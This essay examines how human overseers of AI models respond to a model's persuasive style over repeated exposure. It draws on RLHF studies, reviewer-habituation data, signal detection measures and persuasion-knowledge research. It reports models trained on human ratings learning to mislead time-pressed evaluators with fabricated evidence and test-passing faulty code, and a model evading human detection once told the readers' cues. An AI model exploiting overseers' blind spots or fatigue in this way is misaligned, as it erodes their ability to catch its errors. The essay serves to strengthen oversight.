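# How human overseers adapt to an AI's rhetorical style over repeated exposure

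## What overseers judge, and why style affects the verdict

Human oversight of an AI system depends on people who judge its output and can reject it. These overseers rate a model's answers during training, approve its work during use, or check that work afterwards. Many judge one model for months and come to know how it writes. Familiarity might teach them not to be swayed by a persuasive style, but it might also make them suspicious of everything, or merely less attentive. Few experiments have followed the same people through repeated encounters with a persuasive AI (one used Claude and DeepSeek models), so much of the evidence comes from research on advertising, advice and reputation.

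A hypothetical analyst in a procurement office approves reports on possible suppliers, all written by one model, at a rate of about twenty each working day, or four hundred a month. Checking a report fully means tracing every statement back to accounts, contracts and court records, and the analyst has time to do that for two reports a day. The analyst judges the rest using only the text and some general knowledge of the trade. After a few months, the model's style is familiar. Each report opens with the recommendation, gives the reasons in order of strength, dismisses the main objection in half a sentence, and states every claim with equal confidence.

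### Where human judgment enters

Developers use ratings to shape a model before anyone relies on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a rater with little time believes it is correct, and what score the reward model gives it. These can differ, and the training acts directly only on the score. If raters favour a way of writing for its own sake, the model will write that way more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats style as the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does, and gives a warmer tone and heavy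 use of lists as examples.

Approval comes later, when a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files for someone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a single action but reject 39% of its plans. People evidently read a plan more closely than yet another permission request after dozens in one afternoon.

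In an audit, someone rechecks a sample of finished work with more time and, ideally, the original sources. An auditor who only rereads the text is in much the same position as the analyst.

### Why a judge who cannot check leans on style

Readers who cannot test a claim still have to decide whether to accept it, so they rely on what they can see in the text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes tone, fluency and length as shortcuts people use to estimate expertise, especially under time pressure. These shortcuts have some basis with human writers, since someone who has read a document can usually write about it in detail, but a language model can produce that detail whether or not it has read the document.

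In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people recruited online, most without expertise in the topics, 40 questions each with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Ranking the answers by the model's internal probabilities, which participants never saw, would put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right from wrong. The experiment measured first impressions in single sessions with models that are now old, so it doesn't show what effect months of practice would have.

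Confident wording has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters were less likely to find errors in more assertive outputs. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied length in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge a model's reasoning on critical-thinking questions, with errors planted in about half of the conclusions. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length responses, but only 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, but they count against the idea that longer text always persuades more.

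RLHF can turn these habits of raters into habits of the model. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. They approved more of the outputs produced after RLHF, though these were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, and the share of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent as much time on the outputs produced after RLHF as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so lack of effort does not explain the change. When the researchers instead trained the models on true correctness, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

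Some of what misled the evaluators went beyond style in the narrow sense. The trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The models were small and from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern with other models in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which used language models in place of human raters. They looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that a rater had accepted after seeing only the answer. One model's written justifications led raters to catch 72% of these errors before the model underwent preference training, which also teaches it to produce preferred outputs. After that training, raters caught 60%.

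A model's style does not come entirely from the people who rated it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model that gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The human ratings showed only a faint bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones, and raters slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. The raters' mild preference seems to have become much stronger somewhere between the ratings and the reward model.

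Style can carry information that an overseer would lose by ignoring it altogether. Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" accompanied answers the model was likely to get wrong. In those cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the default explanations. The analyst has difficulty because the supplier reports sound equally sure whether or not the evidence is good.

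### From a familiar manner to a corrected judgment

The recurring features of wording, tone and argument by which a reader can recognise a particular model's persuasion make up its persuasive signature. Discounting means giving a message less weight because of what one believes about its source or style. For the analyst to move from the signature to a sound discount takes four steps:

1. Recognise the style. The analyst notices that the reports habitually dispose of the main objection in half a sentence.
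2. Infer what it means. The habit may be a sign of weak evidence, or the model may write this way about good and bad suppliers alike. Consumer researchers use the term persuasion knowledge for what people understand about persuaders' tactics and motives, and about how to respond to them.
3. Correct the judgment. The analyst gives the half-sentence less weight in the report at hand, by roughly the right amount.
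4. Retain the correction. The discount has to survive a holiday, a busy quarter and several hundred more reports.

An overseer can fail at any of these points. One may recognise a model's prose instantly without knowing whether it predicts error. Another may know that smooth dismissals are a bad sign but still approve the report when tired or rushed at the end of the week.

### What long exposure can do

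If all four steps go well, the result is selective discounting, in which the overseer resists the model's wrong claims more but still accepts its right ones.

An overseer who learns only to distrust the model will resist its correct claims as well as its wrong ones. Training and warnings can push people toward this blanket distrust. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against this bias may lead people to discount outputs too heavily, and that providers may have an incentive to design for this because it fits the law's aim of limiting risk.

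Repeated exposure can also make overseers more accepting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general.

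Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This inference is weaker than it looks, because comments are only a proxy for inspection and a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The researchers also didn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and the agents received updates during the period, so the higher approval may have been partly or wholly deserved.

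Anthropic's test of its permission requests avoids this problem because the right answer was known. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people at different points in a session. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, but the drop is large even with these caveats.

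More approval does not necessarily mean less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which covers a separate Anthropic study, describes experienced users who let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual.

### Separating better judgment from more suspicion

To tell these outcomes apart, we have to measure separately how an overseer treats right claims and wrong claims. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, provides the measures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to monitoring AI systems.

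The theory assumes that each claim strikes the overseer as more or less credible. Right claims seem more credible on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Let H be the share of right claims the overseer accepts and F the share of wrong claims the overseer accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

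d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average right claim and the average wrong claim as the overseer experiences them. When d′ is zero, the overseer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A negative value means that the overseer leans towards accepting, and a higher value means more suspicion. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that instructions, incentives and time pressure can all move the criterion. It can therefore shift without the overseer learning anything about the model.

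Suppose the analyst judges 100 correct claims and 100 incorrect ones in the first month, and again after a year. The table shows invented results for the first month and three possible results after a year.

| | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | All claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 90 | 60 | 75% | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Blanket distrust | 70 | 30 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
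| Selective discounting | 85 | 15 | 50% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Growing acceptance | 97 | 80 | 89% | 1.0 | −1.4 |

Acceptance falls from 75% to 50% under both blanket distrust and selective discounting, so a manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell which had happened. Under blanket distrust, the analyst is no better at telling good claims from bad ones than in the first month, and now rejects 30 good claims instead of 10.

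Overall accuracy can mislead just as badly. If the model is right nine times in ten, the first-month analyst is correct in 85% of cases. Growing acceptance raises that to 89%, even though the analyst now lets through four wrong claims in five. Selective discounting leaves it at 85%, even though the analyst now stops most of the errors. Zhu and colleagues note that someone who accepted every answer from such a model would score 90% without reading any of its reasoning. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise criticizes studies that report only accuracy and agreement with the AI, since neither reveals a shift in the threshold.

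In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to people who received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, even though they were markedly reluctant to change their minds. The advice was mostly a prediction without an argument, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to persuasive prose.

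A high criterion can be appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for setting the criterion, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An overseer should demand strong evidence before rejecting anything when errors are rare and overturning a true statement does serious harm. When a missed error could do great harm, more suspicion is justified, even if it means rejecting more true statements.

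The measures assume that credibility follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong claims. If that assumption fails, d′ changes with the criterion. The measures also require someone to know which claims were wrong. The analyst fully checks about forty reports a month, so if one in ten is wrong, F is calculated from only four cases. If the analyst was inclined to accept all four, F would be 1 and its z-value infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. This makes the z-value finite, but the estimate still comes from only four reports.

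## How people learn to recognise a model's style

Overseers can only correct for a model's style once they can tell it apart from the subject matter. A procurement analyst might read a model's report on a steel mill in the morning and its report on a catering firm in the afternoon. The details about furnaces and allergens come from the suppliers, while features that appear in both reports, such as giving the main objection only half a sentence, come from the model.

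For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, then asked other models to name the developer behind each text and list the features that pointed to it. A feature entered a developer's profile only if the judging model cited it for at least 25% of that developer's texts of one kind. That share also had to be at least 15 percentage points higher than any other developer's, and at least 1.5 times as large. For example, a habit cited in 40% of one developer's opinion pieces and no more than 20% of any other's would count, but one cited in 60% of one developer's and 50% of another's would not.

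The profiles cover vocabulary, sentence patterns, structure and level of confidence. OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. Anthropic's Claude tends to grant an opposing point before countering it. Google's Gemini uses many adjectives, intensifiers and clichés. Punctuation differs too. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and GPT leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. The best judge, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from these three companies. The signatures clearly exist, but the judges were AI models, so we can't tell from this result whether a human reader would notice them.

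### The wrong cues that untrained readers trust

Early experiments suggested that people would not learn to recognise a model's style. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and holiday-rental listings, and asked which ones a language model had written. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying them for accuracy made almost no difference, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2% accuracy).

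Participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by chance, because they shared mistaken beliefs. They took grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, although all three were more common in the human texts. Mentions of family made a text seem human but were no more common in human texts than in the model's.

Two of the participants' cues did work, since nonsensical and repetitive passages were more common in the model's texts. A rule based on these cues alone would have reached 58.8% accuracy. Participants noticed such passages to some extent but gave too much weight to the misleading cues. When the researchers selected AI texts that fitted people's idea of human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

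### What immediate feedback teaches

Milička and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, had more success with feedback. They took the openings of Czech texts in many genres and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with a passage of similar length from the original. Each of 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated, saw 17 scored pairs in one session. For each pair, participants chose the text that was easier to read, then the one they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned the right answer after every pair, while the other saw its results only at the end.

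The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), and the group without it was right 55.4% of the time (52.0% to 58.7%). With feedback, each further trial raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, so the odds more than doubled over the session. The group without feedback showed no reliable improvement from practice alone.

Average confidence was similar with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3), but feedback changed how confidence related to accuracy. Without feedback, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 13% lower odds of being right, and at the highest confidence level, participants were right less than half the time. When participants felt sure, those who had received feedback were right much more often than those who had not.

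A false belief about readability probably explains much of this. Participants found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was human-written, so a clearer difference could make them more confident in the wrong answer. They also expected AI writing to be formal, cohesive and heavy with nouns, which helped only when a pair fit that pattern. Some participants in the group without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because nothing prompted them to drop a bad rule.

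Feedback weakened participants' belief that the more readable text was written by a human, but did not remove it. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when a participant found the human text easier to read. With feedback, they were still more than three times as high.

It isn't clear why feedback worked here and failed for Jakesch and colleagues. The earlier team had customised its models to write self-descriptions, which may have left a less distinctive style to learn. Milička and colleagues showed the two texts side by side, so every correction came with a direct comparison. The studies also differ in language, genre and model, and neither isolates the cause.

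### Why some readers need no training

Some people had already learned to recognise AI writing before anyone tested them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers labelled each article as human or AI and explained each decision in a paragraph. They received no feedback on their mistakes.

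Four of the nine readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI, but also 53% of the human ones. The other five, who often used models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% of the human ones. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. Across five rounds with different models and attempts at disguise, the experienced readers' majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

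Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while experienced readers looked for particular words that models favour, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%. They also noticed that invented experts all spoke in the same way. Almost two thirds of GPT-4o's articles contained someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five experienced readers noticed the names.

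A larger study with more varied texts gave a less encouraging result. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,943 judgments by 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Accuracy was around 59%. Each person made about 37 judgments on average, but the gain from practice was only 0.1% to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible.

| Study | Readers | Texts | Correct |
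|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 4,600 participants | Self-descriptions | 50–52% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers without feedback | Pairs of passages, about 100 words each | 55% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers with feedback | Pairs of passages, about 100 words each | 65% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Ten genres | About 59% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people who did not write with AI | Articles by humans and GPT-4o | 52% |
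| Russell and colleagues | 5 people who often wrote with AI | Articles by humans and GPT-4o | 95% |

Experience explains part of the spread, but the kind of experience seems to matter. Milička and colleagues found no relation between how often people used language models and how well they did. Their question covered every sort of use, whereas the experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues worked on the prose itself. Editing a model's sentences requires more attention to wording than asking it for a recipe. However, Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader in their first group of five and then recruited four more with a similar background, so the difference may instead arise because people who edit for a living are better at noticing style.

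An overseer might know a subject well and still not recognise the model's style. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-written application statements from human ones. In another study it covers, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts in academic German.

Recognition also depends on genre and task. Kalashnikova and colleagues found factual and highly structured texts easier to identify than complex genres, and some models easier than others. A model's habits have more chances to appear in an article of several hundred words than in a passage of 100. Milička and colleagues had also told GPT-4o to imitate a human writer's style, which would hide some of its own. Russell and colleagues got their near-perfect score by pooling the judgements of five readers who attended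 to different clues, and individuals did less well. People can also perform well beyond English articles. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% across nine languages and nine subject areas.

Readers who cannot recognise a style may instead judge a text by their general level of trust. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish news texts written by humans from those written by six models. Their average ratings split them into two clusters, one that distrusted nearly every text and one that trusted nearly every text, whether a human or a model had written it.

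### When the model changes

An overseer who has learned one model's style will eventually face a new version or a different model. Russell and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over, using the same five experienced readers. The readers' majority vote was right on every article when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o. It missed one of 30 articles by o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model of a type new to all five readers.

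Individual readers were less reliable than the majority, which matters for an analyst who works alone. One reader, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI words, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's. The same reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round, after flagging none in the first round. A second reader caught all of Claude's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, because they took its contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. The researchers then told o1-Pro to avoid the clues that the readers had listed. The second reader caught none of the new articles, while the majority still caught them all.

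A model's favourite words are an especially poor guide to its style because they change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that use of "delve" in papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, rose sharply into 2024 and had fallen back by 2026. Authors may have started to avoid the word once it became a known giveaway, but the models changed as well. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models no longer used "delve" or "intricate". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared five models and found that style words varied more by year than by company. For example, a Korean model released in December 2024 used the Korean word for "contribute" in 72% of its drafts, close to the 77% for an OpenAI model from the same year.

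Other habits seem to last longer. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the developer of texts by two models released after it. Identifying the exact version was far harder, and Fable 5.2 did so correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. A developer's ways of arguing and arranging a text plausibly survive an update better than its vocabulary does, so an overseer would do well to learn those habits.

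Models from different companies can also have similar styles. Kimi K3 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot, but the three strongest judges attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. An overseer used to Claude might find Kimi K3 familiar and wrongly expect it to make the same kinds of errors.

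Automatic detectors have the same difficulty with new models but can recover quickly. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical writing that caught 20% of proofs by the newly released GPT-6 Astra at first and 75% after retraining. The new examples from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together made up only about 1.5% of the training data. People might likewise need only a few labelled examples after an update, but the experiments on human readers don't test this.

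### Knowing the author is not knowing the truth

All of these experiments tested whether people could tell who wrote a text, not whether they could tell if its claims were true. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its continuations need not be factually correct, and Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy. The d′ of 3.3 for their experienced readers measures how well those readers identified authorship, and the same people might have a d′ near zero for telling a model's true claims from its false ones.

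The analyst already knows that a model wrote every report, and other readers could learn this from a label, so it is more useful to know which reports are wrong. Suppose that 40 of the month's 400 reports contain a serious error. If all 400 dismiss the main objection in half a sentence, noticing the habit leaves the chance of error in any one report at 10%. A less regular feature could help more. If figures without a source appeared in half of the faulty reports and a tenth of the sound ones, the analyst would find them in 56 reports, 20 of which (36%) would be faulty. To discover such a feature, the analyst needs to learn which reports were wrong, which feedback about authorship does not reveal.

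## How recognising a tactic changes the response to it

A procurement analyst may notice that a model always dismisses the main objection in half a sentence, but still give the dismissal as much weight as before. The analyst will discount it only if they recognise it as a persuasion tactic. Consumer researchers have studied this kind of recognition since the 1990s, mostly with advertisements and salespeople, and a few recent experiments have tested it with AI.

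### What people know about persuasion

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what audiences know about persuasion. In their model, someone facing a persuasive message draws on three kinds of knowledge. The analyst's topic knowledge covers suppliers, prices and accounts. Agent knowledge covers the persuader, here the AI model, including its record of mistakes and who developed it. Persuasion knowledge covers tactics, such as raising an objection to seem fair and then dismissing it without answering it.

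According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic. The analyst would then rely on this knowledge most for reports on unfamiliar trades, where errors are also hardest to catch.

Friestad and Wright's "change of meaning" happens when someone recognises a feature as a tactic for the first time. Suppose an analyst reads in a model's report on a supplier that two late deliveries do not affect the overall assessment. At first, the analyst takes this as a finding about the supplier. After seeing a similar sentence in every report, the analyst takes it as the model's usual way of dismissing an objection. The delivery record has not changed, but the analyst no longer treats the sentence as evidence that the late deliveries are unimportant.

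People who recognise a persuasive tactic may still accept the message if they want an accurate view of the topic or a fair opinion of the persuader. *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports four studies in which using persuasion knowledge increased credibility. The analyst might know that citing a dated court record is persuasive, and rightly trust a report more for citing one. Readers need to make such distinctions to discount selectively, because treating every tactic as a warning would lead them to distrust everything.

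### Why a busy reader may not use this knowledge

People can know a tactic well and still fail to think of it at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared people dealing with a salesperson with people who only watched. Those in the conversation had to listen and reply, which left them less capacity to work out the salesperson's motives. Both groups used their persuasion knowledge when an ulterior motive was obvious, but when it was less obvious, the people in the conversation were less likely to use it and judged the salesperson more sincere than the observers did.

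The experiments varied how obvious the motive was by changing the timing of a compliment. Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* explain that flattery readily suggests a wish to sell only when it comes before a purchase. Listeners automatically form a first impression, such as that the salesperson seems nice, and adjusting it for a possible motive is a second step that takes effort. Busy customers were more likely to take this step if they had been reminded of persuasion motives beforehand, even when the reminder had nothing to do with sales. Reminders about motives raised suspicion, but general knowledge of tactics did not.

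An analyst with twenty reports to approve in a day is like the busy customer, while an auditor with time to reread a sample is closer to the observer. The analyst may also see no reason for the model to present a supplier too favourably, since it earns no commission as a salesperson would. But training on human ratings can produce persuasive habits without any commercial motive, and an overseer who looks only for a motive to deceive could miss them.

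However, correction does not always take effort. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013) describes experiments in which people resisted slogans automatically. A slogan that promoted saving made participants say they would spend more. When the researchers drew attention to the slogan's creativity, resistance fell. People have seen thousands of slogans, which may be why they can respond to one as a tactic without deliberate thought. An overseer might develop a similarly quick response to a model's signature style after months of reading, but the experiments also suggest that a quick correction can go too far.

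### How much recognition changes people's evaluations

Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi combined the results of many consumer studies in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021). Persuasion knowledge, or people's understanding of how marketers try to persuade them, generally made them cope more actively with a message and judge the marketer's actions less favourably, though results varied considerably. The effect on these judgements was stronger when a pitch seemed personalised, when the product was unfamiliar, and among adults rather than children. It was weaker when people were highly involved in the decision. An AI's reports on unfamiliar suppliers might therefore provoke more suspicion than its reports on well-known ones, even if they contained no more errors.

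A meta-analysis of sponsorship disclosures gives a clearer idea of the size of these effects. The disclosures tell people that a company paid for an article, video or post that might otherwise seem independent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers based on 57 data sets, with 473 effect sizes and almost 279,000 respondents. The correlations below compare people who saw a disclosure with those who did not.

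| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism | 0.11 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

If the two groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. The fall in brand attitude is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the fall in intention is about a twentieth. Disclosures therefore changed people's understanding of the content much more than their intentions.

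Eisend and colleagues also separated the effects of recognising an advertisement and understanding its persuasive intent. Recognition helped people remember the brand but had no significant overall effect on their attitude to it (−0.02). Understanding the intent had a clear negative effect (−0.33), partly because it increased resistance and lowered credibility. The researchers built this chain from correlations reported in different studies, so they partly assumed the order of cause and effect. Some of the correlations also came from only a few studies. If the chain holds for AI text, telling the analyst that a model wrote a report would do little by itself. The analyst would also need to understand how the report's wording is likely to affect a reader.

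The wording of a disclosure affected which kind of knowledge it produced. Disclosures containing the word "advertising" had a stronger effect on recognition than those without it (0.42 against 0.20). Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent had a stronger effect on understanding that intent than those that didn't (0.45 against 0.20), although the 0.45 figure comes from only six effects.

Timing mattered more for evaluations. When the disclosure came after the content, its correlation with brand attitude was −0.35, compared with −0.05 for disclosures at other times. The corresponding correlations with credibility were −0.42 and −0.01. Understanding of persuasive intent was about the same in both cases, although the researchers had expected late disclosures to activate more persuasion knowledge. Late disclosures may lower evaluations because people resent having read an advertisement without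 knowing it. An overseer who knows from the start that a model wrote the text is more like the people who saw an early disclosure, for whom the effects were small.

Evidence on change over time is indirect. Eisend and colleagues found that the negative effect of disclosures on brand attitudes was weaker in later studies, while the effects on persuasion knowledge stayed stable. People may have become used to disclosures while still understanding them. However, the studies from different years could also differ in their products and participants.

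In *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, a separate meta-analysis of 140 papers and 162 data sets, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) found that persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a certain level and then fell. Heavy exposure might likewise teach overseers about a model's tactics at first and later make them less attentive. But spending is only a rough proxy for exposure, and the curve does not track individuals through a series of messages, so we can't tell from it whether an analyst's knowledge would peak, or after how many reports.

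In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) criticise the field for demonstrating effects without sufficiently explaining them. They suggest drawing on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slower, more deliberate thinking. Such a theory might explain why people correct for slogans automatically but need spare attention to see through a compliment. Isaac and Calder also want researchers to look beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, in which companies publish useful or entertaining material to promote themselves. A supplier report is more like that material than like a slogan, because it informs and persuades in the same sentences.

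### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

In Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model, people who recognise an influence on their judgment adjust for it according to their beliefs about which way it has pushed them and how far. Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, call these beliefs naive theories. People who misjudge the size of the bias will correct too little or too much, and people who get its direction wrong will make the judgment worse. Wanting to be accurate is often not enough to start a correction, because people must also notice that something may be biasing them.

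Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible correction processes in social judgment*, tested how people respond when told to correct for the likability of a message's source. When participants thought little about the message, likability influenced them, and they adjusted for it when told to. When they thought carefully, likability had no influence without the instruction, but the instruction still made them adjust, so the dislikable source became more persuasive than the likable one.

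Warning an overseer about a model's style could cause a similar mistake. An analyst who reads a report closely may already be judging it on its evidence. If the analyst then marks it down for smooth prose, this penalises the supplier for a bias that never affected the judgment.

Suppose the analyst scores each report's credibility out of 100 and approves any report above 65. In plain prose, sound reports would average 70 and faulty ones 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The model's style adds 10 points to every report. The analyst tries to correct for this by subtracting the number of points they believe the style adds.

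| Analyst's belief about the style | Correction | Sound reports approved | Faulty reports approved | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | None | 93% | 69% | −1.0 |
| It adds 5 points | −5 | 84% | 50% | −0.5 |
| It adds 10 points (true) | −10 | 69% | 31% | 0.0 |
| It adds 20 points | −20 | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
| It lowers scores by 5 points | +5 | 98% | 84% | −1.5 |

The last row could describe an analyst who dislikes polished prose and worries about being too harsh on it. This analyst adds points to reports that already score too high.

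If 40 of the month's 400 reports are faulty, an analyst who makes no correction approves about 28 of them and rejects 24 of the 360 sound reports. With the accurate correction, the analyst approves about 12 faulty reports but rejects 111 sound ones. If the analyst subtracts 20 points instead, three faulty reports are approved and 249 sound ones are rejected.

Sensitivity, d′, is 1.0 in every row. Subtracting the same number from every report's score lowers sound and faulty reports equally, so even a perfectly accurate belief about the style changes only the criterion. To improve d′, the analyst needs to correct for a feature that is more common in faulty reports, such as figures without a source. In the earlier example, these appeared in half of the faulty reports and a tenth of the sound ones. Taking 10 points off only the reports with such figures lowers the faulty average by 5 points and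 the sound average by 1. This widens the gap between the averages from 10 points to 14 and makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

People do not reliably correct for a bias by the right amount on their own. The essay *Overcoming Bias* quotes a 1994 review of experiments in which researchers warned people about a source of bias or drew their attention to it. This awareness removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people adjusted too little or too much.

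### Labels and disclosures in experiments with AI

The simplest way to test recognition in AI persuasion is to tell people that a model wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans recruited online in July 2024. Each participant read one message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose issues on which few people would already have firm opinions. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the version each participant saw was credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert, or had no author named. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

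The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Support rose slightly less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (−1.04 points, −2.89 to 0.80). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result. The label also had no significant effect on judgments of the message's accuracy or intentions to share it.

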